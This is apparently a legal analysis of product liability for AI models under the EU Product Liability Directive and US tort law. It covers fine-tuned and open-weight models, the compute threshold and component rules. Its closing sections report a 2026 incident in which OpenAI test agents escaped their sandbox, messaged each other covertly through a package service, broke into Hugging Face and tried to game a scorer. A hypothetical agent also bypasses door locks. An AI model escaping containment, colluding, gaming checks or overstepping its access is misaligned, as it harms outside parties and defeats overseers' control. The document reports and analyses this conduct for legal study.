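A model's abilities can be observed as soon as its training ends, whereas a drug's side effect may take twenty years to appear, and experiments cannot speed that up much. Harding and Sharadin take having a capability to mean succeeding reliably when trying, so on their account anyone who had given the tuned model a locked switch and a reason to open it would have found the defect right away. The defence requires the company to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Taken literally, it would almost never apply to AI, because somebody could nearly always have discovered a fixed model's defect by running the right test.

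The difficulty is knowing which test to run. Suppose a developer trains its model on 2,000 collections of data and wants to test what each pair might produce. At $5 per test, checking all of the about two million pairs would cost $10 million, which a large developer could afford but a small firm could not. Checking every combination of three collections would take 1.3 billion tests and cost almost $7 billion. It would be odd to call a defect discoverable because someone could have found it by spending more than the product will ever earn, but the text of the PLD contains no exception for cost.

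A court could take a middle course and ask whether a known testing method, published anywhere in the world, would probably have revealed the ability at a realistic scale. This would be stricter than negligence, because the firm could not excuse itself by pointing to its own resources or to industry practice. It would also preserve the defence for abilities that no existing method could find. In the example, the software firm would probably lose. Trying an agent on a locked device is an obvious test for a company that sells models for operating equipment, and it reveals the ability even if nobody knows where the ability came from.

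The defence may be stronger where the ability depends on something that did not exist when the model was sold. If the switch manufacturer added the two-minute opening in a later update, no earlier test of the model could have found a way through it. It would then be doubtful whether the model was defective at all, because courts must judge it together with the products that its maker could foresee.

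Better testing methods raise a related problem, because a technique invented in 2028 might find an ability in a model released in 2026. A developer that no longer controls the model by then keeps the defence, but one still running it on its own servers probably loses the defence from the day the technique becomes accessible. The rule usefully encourages developers to withdraw or retest old models, but it also gives them an undesirable reason to give up control early.

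### Does liability bring out information?

Sharkey supports product liability mainly because it forces companies to produce information. She compares AI with medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration examines a drug's trials before approving it, but new dangers almost always appear once a much larger and more varied population takes the drug. The manufacturer learns of them first, and the prospect of lawsuits encourages it to keep monitoring and to report what it finds. The regulator can then tighten its requirements. AI does not yet have comparable regulation before release, so Sharkey thinks product liability could fill the gap until it does and give future regulators the evidence they need to write good rules.

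The comparison with drugs is strongest for abilities that appear only in use. Nobody will test every combination of model, tools and data in advance, so much of the evidence comes from what happens after release. But drug companies report to a regulator that can act on what it collects. Without such a regulator, a lawsuit may produce information that only the two sides ever see. Garcia, for example, settled before a trial that might have made the companies' documents public. The PLD partly addresses this by requiring member states to publish their appeal courts' final judgments, with a public database for the whole EU, but settled cases produce no judgments.

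Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages investigation also applies here, though how much depends on the rule about unknown dangers. If companies were liable only for dangers they actually knew about, they would be safest not looking for them. The European standard removes that incentive, because the company's actual knowledge does not matter. But it still gives companies a reason not to publish new methods of finding dangerous abilities, since publication makes the knowledge accessible and so weakens the defence for every company, including the one that published. A company is safer testing in private and fixing what it finds, but then the rest of the industry does not learn from its findings.

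### Harms that product liability does not reach

In Europe, the clinic has no claim for the vaccines under the PLD, however defective the model was. The PLD compensates only natural persons and does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the vaccines were the stock of a business. American product liability law generally covers damage to business property other than the product itself, so the clinic would be better off in the United States if it could establish that the model is a product.

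| Loss | US product liability | PLD |
|---|---|---|
| A patient falls ill after receiving a spoiled vaccine | Covered | Covered |
| The clinic's vaccines spoil | Covered | Not covered |
| A tenant's own insulin spoils in the same power cut | Covered | Covered |
| The clinic cancels appointments but nothing spoils | Generally not covered | Not covered |
| The agent deletes a tenant's family photographs | Unclear | Covered, mainly for the cost of restoring them |
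| The agent deletes the clinic's files | Unclear | Not covered |

The most important omission from the EU Product Liability Directive (PLD) for agents is lost money, since agents increasingly pay bills and place orders. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault under the PLD for injuries to people, but not for money that the agent loses. Invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim either. Medically recognised psychological harm is, but *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) notes that it remains unclear which conditions will qualify and what medical evidence courts will demand.

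Product liability law also assumes that somebody has supplied a product. In the United States, the defendant must be a commercial seller or distributor, so a developer whose model causes damage during internal tests would normally face a negligence claim instead. The PLD is slightly broader, because it covers a product that a company makes for its own use and first uses commercially in the EU, even if nobody sells it. A developer that used an unreleased model to run its European offices might therefore be liable, but one that was only testing a model in California probably would not be.

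Stolen weights fall more clearly outside the PLD. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product on the market or into service, and the preamble mentions products that leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A thief who sells the model might count as its manufacturer or distributor, but few victims will find a thief who can pay. These exclusions are a problem when unplanned capabilities cause harm, because the most capable and least understood models are often still unreleased.

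### Two proposals for reform

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products by statute. People could sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, and products that were unreasonably dangerous when sold. The bill defines harm more widely than the traditional definition does, including some financial and psychological injuries. A design claim would generally require a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill would therefore settle whether a model is a product but do little to settle whether developers are liable for capabilities they didn't expect. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

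The EU took the opposite course with its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have kept carelessness as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the 2022 proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. Businesses could have used the directive's rules too, so the withdrawal hurts the claimants whom the PLD leaves out, such as the clinic.

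The European Parliament debated reviving the withdrawn AI Liability Directive in October 2026. Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake, and the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, already provides a full set of rules, but she did not address compensation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing. Stanciuc mentions one from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals.

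### Which countries are ready?

The PLD binds companies only through national law, which each member state has to pass by 9 December 2026. Several will be late. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Freeman and colleagues report that Croatia and Lithuania had adopted theirs by August 2026. The German parliament passed a law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft and no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). In June, Faegre Drinker found no meaningful public progress in thirteen countries, including France, Spain and Poland, though two of the thirteen, Lithuania and Cyprus, have made progress since then.

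Delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. In a country without the new law, judges must follow the PLD when interpreting the old law, as far as the old law's wording allows, and a victim who is worse off because of the delay may be able to sue the state. Even in countries with the new law, the old law applies to products put on the market before 9 December 2026. It is based on a 1985 directive that does not mention software, so someone harmed by a model released in November 2026 may still have to argue that software is a product.

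## Who answers when a third party has fine-tuned the model?

Changing a product can also change which law applies to it. Suppose the developer in the clinic's case published its model in 2025, and the software firm starts selling its fine-tuned version in January 2027. The PLD treats a product that someone substantially modifies and then supplies as a new product. The software firm could therefore be liable under the PLD, while the 1985 rules still govern the developer. The clinic can't claim under the PLD because it is a business, but a tenant in the same block can if the power cut spoils their insulin.

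### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Under the PLD, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it to commercial use counts as a manufacturer.

Other safety rules sometimes define which modifications count as substantial. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and the European Commission notes that substantially modifying one may require a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. An agent that manages one office block is probably not high-risk. Where no such rule applies, a change is substantial under the PLD if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing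 one or increase the risk.

Training a general model to operate building equipment probably meets the condition about hazards. Whether it meets the other condition depends on the developer's risk assessment, which the software firm may never have seen. If that assessment predicted that customers would fine-tune the model to operate equipment, the firm can argue that its modification was not substantial. A careful developer might then keep liability that a careless one would pass on. Courts could avoid this odd result by requiring the assessment to have foreseen the particular change, so that a general remark about fine-tuning would not cover a model that learns to defeat locks. The preamble treats a changed risk profile as enough, but it can't override the articles.

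Control is harder to judge. A manufacturer keeps control of a modification that it "authorises or consents to". When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer holds the weights and runs the training, so a court would probably find that it had control. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the weights. If the wording is taken literally, that permission is consent, and the developer would remain responsible for every modified version.

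The European Parliament and Council probably didn't intend an open licence to count as consent to every modification. They explain in the preamble that a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible to add one or by failing to prohibit it. An open licence goes further than failing to prohibit modification. But a developer that doesn't know who has downloaded its model has no control in the ordinary sense, and courts will probably look for consent to the particular modification.

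### Parts the modifier left alone

A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. This rule works well for physical goods. A workshop that puts a new motor in a washing machine should not pay when the original door lock fails.

A neural network has no separate part comparable to a door lock. Retraining all the weights changes nearly every one of them slightly. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so the software firm might call them the unaffected part, but the weights and the adapter together produce the model's behaviour. A court would do better to compare how the original and the tuned model behave when given the same locked switch, as Hacker and Holweg suggest.

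| Original model | Tuned model | Likely result for the tenant under the PLD |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past the lock | Gets past it just as often | Claim against the developer; the software firm may escape |
| Is able to, but refuses | Gets past the lock | Claim against the software firm, and perhaps the developer |
| Cannot get past the lock | Gets past the lock | Claim against the software firm |

If the original model could get past the lock but refused to, the firm will say that the ability came from the developer. That should not excuse the firm, because its training removed the refusal and made the product unsafe. The tenant could also argue that the developer's model was defective from the start, because people are entitled to expect a model offered for fine-tuning to keep its safeguards after ordinary fine-tuning. The developer would reply that the defect arose after release, which is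 a defence unless the modification was within the developer's control.

The software firm may not be able to use the escape for unaffected parts, which exists only for modifiers. It probably sells the tuned model under its own name, and anyone who presents itself as a product's maker in this way is a manufacturer whether or not it modified anything. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components it builds into its product. The firm would therefore want the court to see it as a modifier, while the tenant's lawyer would describe it as an ordinary manufacturer that used somebody else's model as a component.

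### The one-third threshold

The AI Act gives "providers" of general-purpose models duties such as documenting the model, but it doesn't compensate anyone. The Act doesn't specify when a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) considers the firm a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

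A common estimate of training compute is 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Suppose the developer trained a 70-billion-weight model on 7 trillion tokens. That took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is about 9.8 × 10^23. If the software firm trains three times on 8,000 repair tickets of 500 tokens each, it trains on 12 million tokens and uses about 5 × 10^18 operations. It would have to use almost 200,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Since both versions have the same number of weights, the firm would become a provider only if it trained on more than 2.3 trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used.

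If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model carries systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Even the lower threshold would be more than 6,000 times the firm's compute.

The Commission knows that few modifiers currently meet its criterion for counting as a provider. It describes the criterion as forward-looking and may change it as modifications grow. A modifier that becomes a provider generally has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to such models.

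The one-third threshold seems not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the AI Act amendments that took effect in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but mentions no change to the threshold. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that enforcement did change on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million.

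artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out that modifiers still can't be sure of their legal position. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also apply only to the AI Act, so the software firm could be far below the threshold for a provider and still be a manufacturer under the PLD.

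### Cheap changes with large effects

The Commission expects that anyone who modifies a model using a third of its original compute will change it significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. That is plausible, but smaller modifications aren't necessarily safe. The fine-tuning experiments showed that small datasets can change a model's behaviour broadly or weaken its refusals. As Hacker and Holweg point out, a compute threshold also misses changes that involve no training, such as a new standing instruction or a collection of documents for the model to search.

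There are several other ways to become a provider under the AI Act, with some strange results. On Hacker and Holweg's reading, a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even if people check the results. But a company that fine-tunes a general model on hate speech would have no provider duties under the compute threshold unless its dataset were enormous.

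Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually pass the scan, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's archive would not. Fine-tuning on news reports about crimes would also fail, because the model might start accusing innocent people. Hacker and Holweg considered requiring every modifier to prove by thorough testing that its model had not become riskier, but rejected this because many modifiers lack the skill or staff.

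The scan is a clear improvement where the danger is visible in the data or the intended use. It is less useful for unplanned capabilities, because it can't find an effect that nobody has thought of. Hacker and Holweg give well-curated industrial data as an example of material that generally raises no major concern, and a hurried reviewer would probably put ten years of repair tickets in that category.

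A reviewer could partly solve this by focusing less on the data and more on what the model will control. Anyone who asked what equipment the software firm's customers would connect to its model would have thought of switches. That should be reason enough to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning, which takes far fewer resources than a full safety evaluation.

Hacker and Holweg also want the two laws to match, so that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the PLD, and vice versa. This would be simpler for companies, but a regulator needs a rule that companies can apply before any harm occurs, while a court already knows what went wrong. It would be a mistake to excuse a modifier from paying for an injury because its modification had looked harmless in advance. Matching the laws on the compute threshold alone would be worse, since almost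 no modifier would then count as a manufacturer.

### Should regulators target modifiers or developers?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risky modifications. Regulators could put duties directly on modifiers, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. This reaches whoever made the change, but there are many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, and they often know too little about the original model to test it well. Regulators could instead require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modifications, perhaps by limiting which ones they allow. Developers are fewer and usually richer, but they can't predict every modification, and they might become so restrictive that useful versions never appear. The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law applies to modifiers.

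Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both developers and those who modify their models. When a government regulates developers, they recommend that it include some duties regarding modifications. They would add targeted rules for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for models that developers keep on their own servers, because a developer can refuse to fine-tune a model on a suspicious dataset or test the result before the customer uses it.

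The developer of an open-weight model can't limit modifications after release. A duty on the developer would therefore have to apply before release, requiring it to test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards and to choose safeguards that are harder to remove. One option is to filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, though this probably wouldn't suit a skill such as opening locks.

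### Altered products in US law

In the United States, strict liability under the second edition of the *Restatement of Torts* requires that the product reach its user without substantial change. A manufacturer can therefore defend itself by showing that an alteration made after the sale caused the injury.

New York's highest court applied this defence strictly in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine then caught a 17-year-old worker's hand. Despite evidence that the manufacturer knew about such alterations, the court held that it was not liable, reasoning that a manufacturer does not have to design safety features that nobody can defeat. Other courts are less lenient towards manufacturers if the alteration was foreseeable. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a manufacturer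 could be liable for failing to design its machine with a foreseeable alteration in mind.

Even in New York, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about the dangers of a foreseeable alteration, including when the alteration would defeat a design claim. The state's highest court held this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder whose safety guard had gone missing while his employer owned it.

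Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals is much like the company that cut a hole in the gate. The software firm is different because it never tried to remove a safeguard. If the developer's documentation explained how to fine-tune the model for specialised work, the firm was using the product as intended, and it would be odd to let the developer call that an alteration. Under *Liriano*, the developer should at least have warned that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals and that anyone modifying the model should test for this. The warning would take almost no effort, improve the developer's position in court, and make a firm that ignored it look careless.

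### Parts that somebody else adds

US courts have also considered what a manufacturer must do about dangerous parts that others add to a safe product. Most of these cases concern asbestos.

In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the families of two US Navy veterans who had developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships sued the makers of pumps, turbines and other equipment. The makers had delivered much of it as "bare metal", without asbestos, and the Navy had added asbestos insulation and parts. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product requires a part if, for example, the manufacturer tells buyers to add it or the product would be useless without it. The dissenting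 judges thought the company that makes the dangerous part should be the one to warn about it.

The decision applies only to maritime law, which has traditionally been especially protective of sailors. The California Supreme Court had reached the opposite result under state law in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012). Patrick O'Neil served on an aircraft carrier in the 1960s, about twenty years after the defendants sold valves and pumps for it. The Navy had long since replaced the original asbestos parts with other companies' products. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product, even if it could have foreseen the danger, unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating the harmful combination.

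Sharkey applies *DeVries* to AI. In her analogy, an image generator is the turbine, and the abuse material on which someone later fine-tunes it is the asbestos. She suggests that a developer that learns of such fine-tuning may have a duty to warn or build safeguards. She reasons that a manufacturer can be liable for risks others add if it had reason to know they would add them, and that the manufacturer is often the party that can most easily prevent the harm.

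The analogy fits her own example poorly. The Supreme Court rejected a rule based on foreseeability alone as too broad, so it asked whether the product requires the part. A turbine may need insulation, but an image generator works without abuse material. A warning would also be pointless, because the people who add this material know what they are doing. And *DeVries* created only a duty to warn, so a duty to build safeguards would have to come from ordinary negligence or design-defect law.

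The comparison works better for ordinary fine-tuning. Some developers publish a "base" model that has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Most customers have little use for it until someone trains it further, so the developer could be said to require that training. The developer also has reason to know that the model may not reliably refuse harmful requests afterwards, and many small firms don't realise this. All three conditions in *DeVries* might therefore hold.

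*O'Neil* protects developers less than it first appears to, because asbestos differs from training data in another way. The asbestos would be just as harmful in any other valve, so the valve contributes nothing to the cancer. Fine-tuning data, however, does nothing without a model, and most of a tuned model's skill usually comes from its original training. A language model is therefore more like the power tools in an earlier case, which the *O'Neil* court distinguished from its own. The action of those tools helped release toxic dust when workers used them with other companies' grinding discs.

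| Rule | Turbine that needs asbestos insulation | Model tuned on repair tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability alone | Maker must warn | Developer must warn |
| *DeVries* | Maker must warn | Developer must warn if the model needs further training to be useful |
| *O'Neil* | Maker usually need not warn | Developer may be liable if the original model contributed substantially |

### Who is liable for open weights?

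A university laboratory that trained the original model and published it free of charge could rely on the PLD's exemption for non-commercial free and open-source software. Putting such software on a public repository or contributing to it does not by itself bring it under the PLD. Non-profit organisations are normally outside the PLD too.

A supplier loses this protection if it charges for the software, or if it asks for personal data and uses them for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The PLD does not address the common practice in AI of giving weights away to attract customers to paid services. A court would probably consider this commercial, since the PLD covers products that businesses supply free of charge.

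It is also unclear which models count as open-source. The PLD's preamble refers to openly shared source code, but many developers publish their weights and not their training data or code. Under the AI Act, the European Commission does not accept licences as open-source if they limit a model to research or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get such permission. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Courts don't have to apply these criteria to the PLD, but they may find them convenient.

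| Release | Is the developer liable under the PLD if the model is defective? |
|---|---|
| A university publishes weights and asks for nothing | No |
| A company publishes weights and sells hosting for the same model | Probably |
| A company requires personal data for its advertising before a download | Yes |
| A firm builds the university's model into a paid product | The firm is liable, but not the university |

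The last row follows from the preamble, under which a manufacturer can be liable for defects in non-commercial open-source software that it builds into its product. This is sensible, because the manufacturer chose the component and makes money from it. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the defence for modifiers. Suppose the software firm proves that the defect was in a part of the university's model that its fine-tuning did not affect. A court that treats the firm as a modifier will not hold it liable, and the university is exempt, so the tenant would have no claim against either under the PLD. A court that treats the firm as a manufacturer using a component would hold it liable. The second approach seems better, since the preamble plainly assumes that somebody in the commercial chain will be liable.

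Open licences usually disclaim all liability, but this has little effect on victims. The PLD forbids contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and the tenant never agreed to the licence. A disclaimer can still affect liability between the developer and the software firm. The PLD's exemption does not rule out every claim against the university, because national negligence law still applies, but the tenant would have to prove that the university was careless in releasing the model.

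### Should open developers be spared?

The main argument for sparing open developers from liability is that they give away something useful and earn no money from it to pay for accidents. A researcher who might owe damages to strangers around the world would probably keep the model private. Openness also helps safety research, and many of the experiments that revealed the dangers of fine-tuning used open-weight models. Open developers also know little about how others use their work.

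But the developer chose to give up that knowledge and control. A company that finds a fault in a model on its own servers can repair the model or switch it off the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a warning and a better version, but it can't make anyone switch to it or delete the old one. It makes little sense for the law to treat a developer more leniently because it chose a form of release it can't reverse. A broad exemption could even encourage companies to publish weights to avoid liability. Victims may also have nobody else to sue, because a modifier can be anonymous or have no money.

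The PLD exempts developers that act outside commerce. This protects hobbyists and most academics without sparing companies that publish weights for business reasons. However, the exemption doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A well-funded non-profit could release a highly capable model without any liability under the PLD, while a two-person company would be fully liable for a simple paid app. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, by contrast, do not apply to models with systemic risk. The PLD would be more coherent if its exemption had the same limit, because the most capable models can do the most harm when released, and their developers are the most likely to be able to afford proper tests.

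### Open image generators and abuse material

The history of open image generators shows how unsettled the law is on these questions. In August 2022, the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions. University researchers and the company Runway had helped develop it. Anyone could download the weights. The licence prohibited using the model to exploit or harm minors, and the accompanying software had a filter for sexual images that users could turn off.

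Much of the training data came from LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images that a German non-profit had collected automatically from the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list linked to more than 3,200 suspected items of child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the list, then published a cleaned version in August 2024. That month, Runway took down its copy of a widely used version of Stable Diffusion, but other copies stayed online.

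The suspected items made up about one in 1.8 million entries, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the model's abilities. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but that the model could also combine what it had learned separately about children and about sexual activity. A victim who sued over the training data would have difficulty proving causation, because the model might have had the same ability without the illegal images. A claim over the release would be stronger, because the developers had included a filter and a ban on harming minors and would struggle to claim they had never thought of the danger.

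Third parties then made the problem much worse. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, reported that offenders were fine-tuning openly released models to produce it, in some cases depicting real victims. The offenders intended this result, although the original developers did not. Under US law, the offenders' modifications are a clear example of substantial alteration. They were also foreseeable, which would matter in a state like New Jersey but might not be enough to make the developers liable in New York.

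Courts have so far dealt mainly with the people who use or adapt these models. US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of minors. In February 2025, the trial judge dismissed on constitutional grounds a charge of possessing such images at home, but let other charges go ahead. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nude pictures of real people, but not the developers of the underlying models. No court appears to have held a developer liable for injuries caused by someone else's fine-tuned version of its open-weight model.

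A copyright case hints at how courts may see model weights. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because the weights did not store them. A prosecutor who tried to treat possession of a model as possession of the illegal images in its training data would face a similar objection.

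Legislators have acted faster than courts, though they have mostly aimed at deliberate wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues describe an offence in the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, that covers AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence targets people who fine-tune a model for this purpose and leaves out developers of general models. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown. It requires online platforms to remove such images but puts no duty on developers as such.

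According to Mayer Brown, the 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act ban systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also ban putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures against such uses. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The second ban does not require bad intent, so it can apply to a company that only wanted to sell a general image generator. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

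Much will depend on whether published weights count as a "system" under the AI Act. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which has further components such as a user interface. Someone who puts an open model into an app without any filter would clearly be covered, but a developer that publishes only the weights could argue that it has supplied only a model. If regulators accept that argument, the duty to add safeguards will fall on whoever builds the app, even though the model's developer had the best opportunity to make it safer before anyone could copy it.

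## Who answers when a model and its tools cause harm together?

A product can be dangerous even when each of its parts is sound. American courts handle such cases with the component-parts rule, which generally protects a part's supplier from liability for the finished product. A supplier can still be liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in an integration that made the product defective, as Google allegedly did in *Garcia*.

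The rule spares suppliers from checking designs they did not help create. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), scalding water overflowed from a tank without safety devices and burned a worker at a New Jersey coffee plant. The state's supreme court held that the company which built the tank to someone else's plans was not liable. The tank was harmless until the plant's owner connected it to other machinery, and the plans were not so obviously dangerous that nobody should have followed them.

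The rule can also leave victims with nobody to pay them. A small firm called Vitek made jaw implants partly from DuPont's Teflon, and the implants broke down inside many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1996 because Teflon is a sound material with many safe uses and Vitek had decided to put it in jaw implants. The developer of a general-purpose model would likewise want to avoid liability for harmful products that other companies build with it.

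### A model, a switch and the company that joins them

In the clinic's case, the agent is the finished product, and its main components are the tuned model and the remote switches. Something that works on its own, such as a truck chassis, can be a component, so a model that answers questions by itself still qualifies.

It is harder to say whether the model is sound. Teflon has the same properties in a frying pan and in a jaw implant, and DuPont could list the important ones, but nobody can write such a list for a model. The software firm sold its model for operating building equipment, which often has locks, so a court could easily find that a tendency to bypass them is a defect in the model itself. The original developer has a better claim that its component was sound, because it published the model for almost any purpose.

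The switch may be defective too. In the version of the story with two datasets, the switch accepts commands without a password for two minutes after a restart. This is a reasonable convenience for a technician standing next to it, but much less reasonable if the manufacturer knows that customers connect the switch to software that restarts devices.

If both components were sound, liability would depend on how far their suppliers helped to build the agent:

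| What the software firm did for the property company | Did it participate substantially? |
|---|---|
| Sold the model with a general manual | No |
| Answered technical questions about connecting switches | Probably not |
| Adapted the model specifically for this agent | Probably |
| Helped decide which switches the agent could operate without approval | Very likely |

A cautious supplier might decide to stay out of its customers' decisions. That would be bad, because the supplier often knows more about the model than the customer does. The *Restatement* reduces this problem by providing that technical advice alone does not count as substantial participation. Courts should be especially reluctant to treat safety advice as participation.

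The rule also leaves a gap when a company builds an agent for its own use. It protects suppliers on the assumption that the maker of the finished product will be liable. But the property company never sold its agent, so under US law it normally owes the clinic only reasonable care. If it was careful and the components were sound, nobody has to pay. The PLD handles this case better, at least for individuals, because it also covers products that companies make for their own commercial use. The tenant who lost insulin could therefore claim against the property company. The maker of a defective component would also be liable, unless it proved that the fault was in the design of the finished product or in the instructions it received.

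### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The component-parts rule helps courts decide which of several companies is responsible. But in the best-documented accident with AI agents so far, one company played almost every role, and it is still not obvious on what legal grounds a court could hold it liable.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

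OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages without permission, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

Training was one of several conditions that together produced this. OpenAI trains some models to share work with other agents, and it believes its models generalised from this and began to communicate in settings where they were supposed to work alone. During training, agents also increasingly cheated on tasks by probing the systems around them, and the training process rewarded some of that cheating.

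OpenAI also gave the agents shared access to an internal service for installing software packages, which they used as a message board. They later reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in that service.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the most its models could do, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The company's monitors for agents' written reasoning also did not run on these tests.

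Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Forlini notes that some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's customers can pay for.

METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce an answer to any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass off their answers as legitimately found. News reports commonly described the break-in instead as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI adds that its own version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the agents gained nothing.

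OpenAI foresaw the hacking skill, since the test existed to measure it. The agents' tendency to pool that skill and use it on an outsider was unplanned. The agents could also do more together than any of them could alone, so a test of single agents would miss this capability.

JFrog, which made the shared service, resembles DuPont more than Vitek. Its software had flaws, which a claimant could call defects in the component. But JFrog sold a tool for managing software packages, and OpenAI decided to make that tool the only opening in an otherwise closed environment for agents trained to find flaws.

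### Who knew what, and when

Most of the following dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the contact on 17 July comes from Forlini.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another | Apparently nobody noticed |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of the messages and some of the internet access |
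| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert during an ExploitGym test | Responders traced it to agents using the service as a message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the service fail | Responders found that the service had a serious security breach; their leaders did not know about the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests after repairs | The company had fixed the flaw it knew about |
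| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public knew, but not whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI still did not know |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |
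| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everybody knew |

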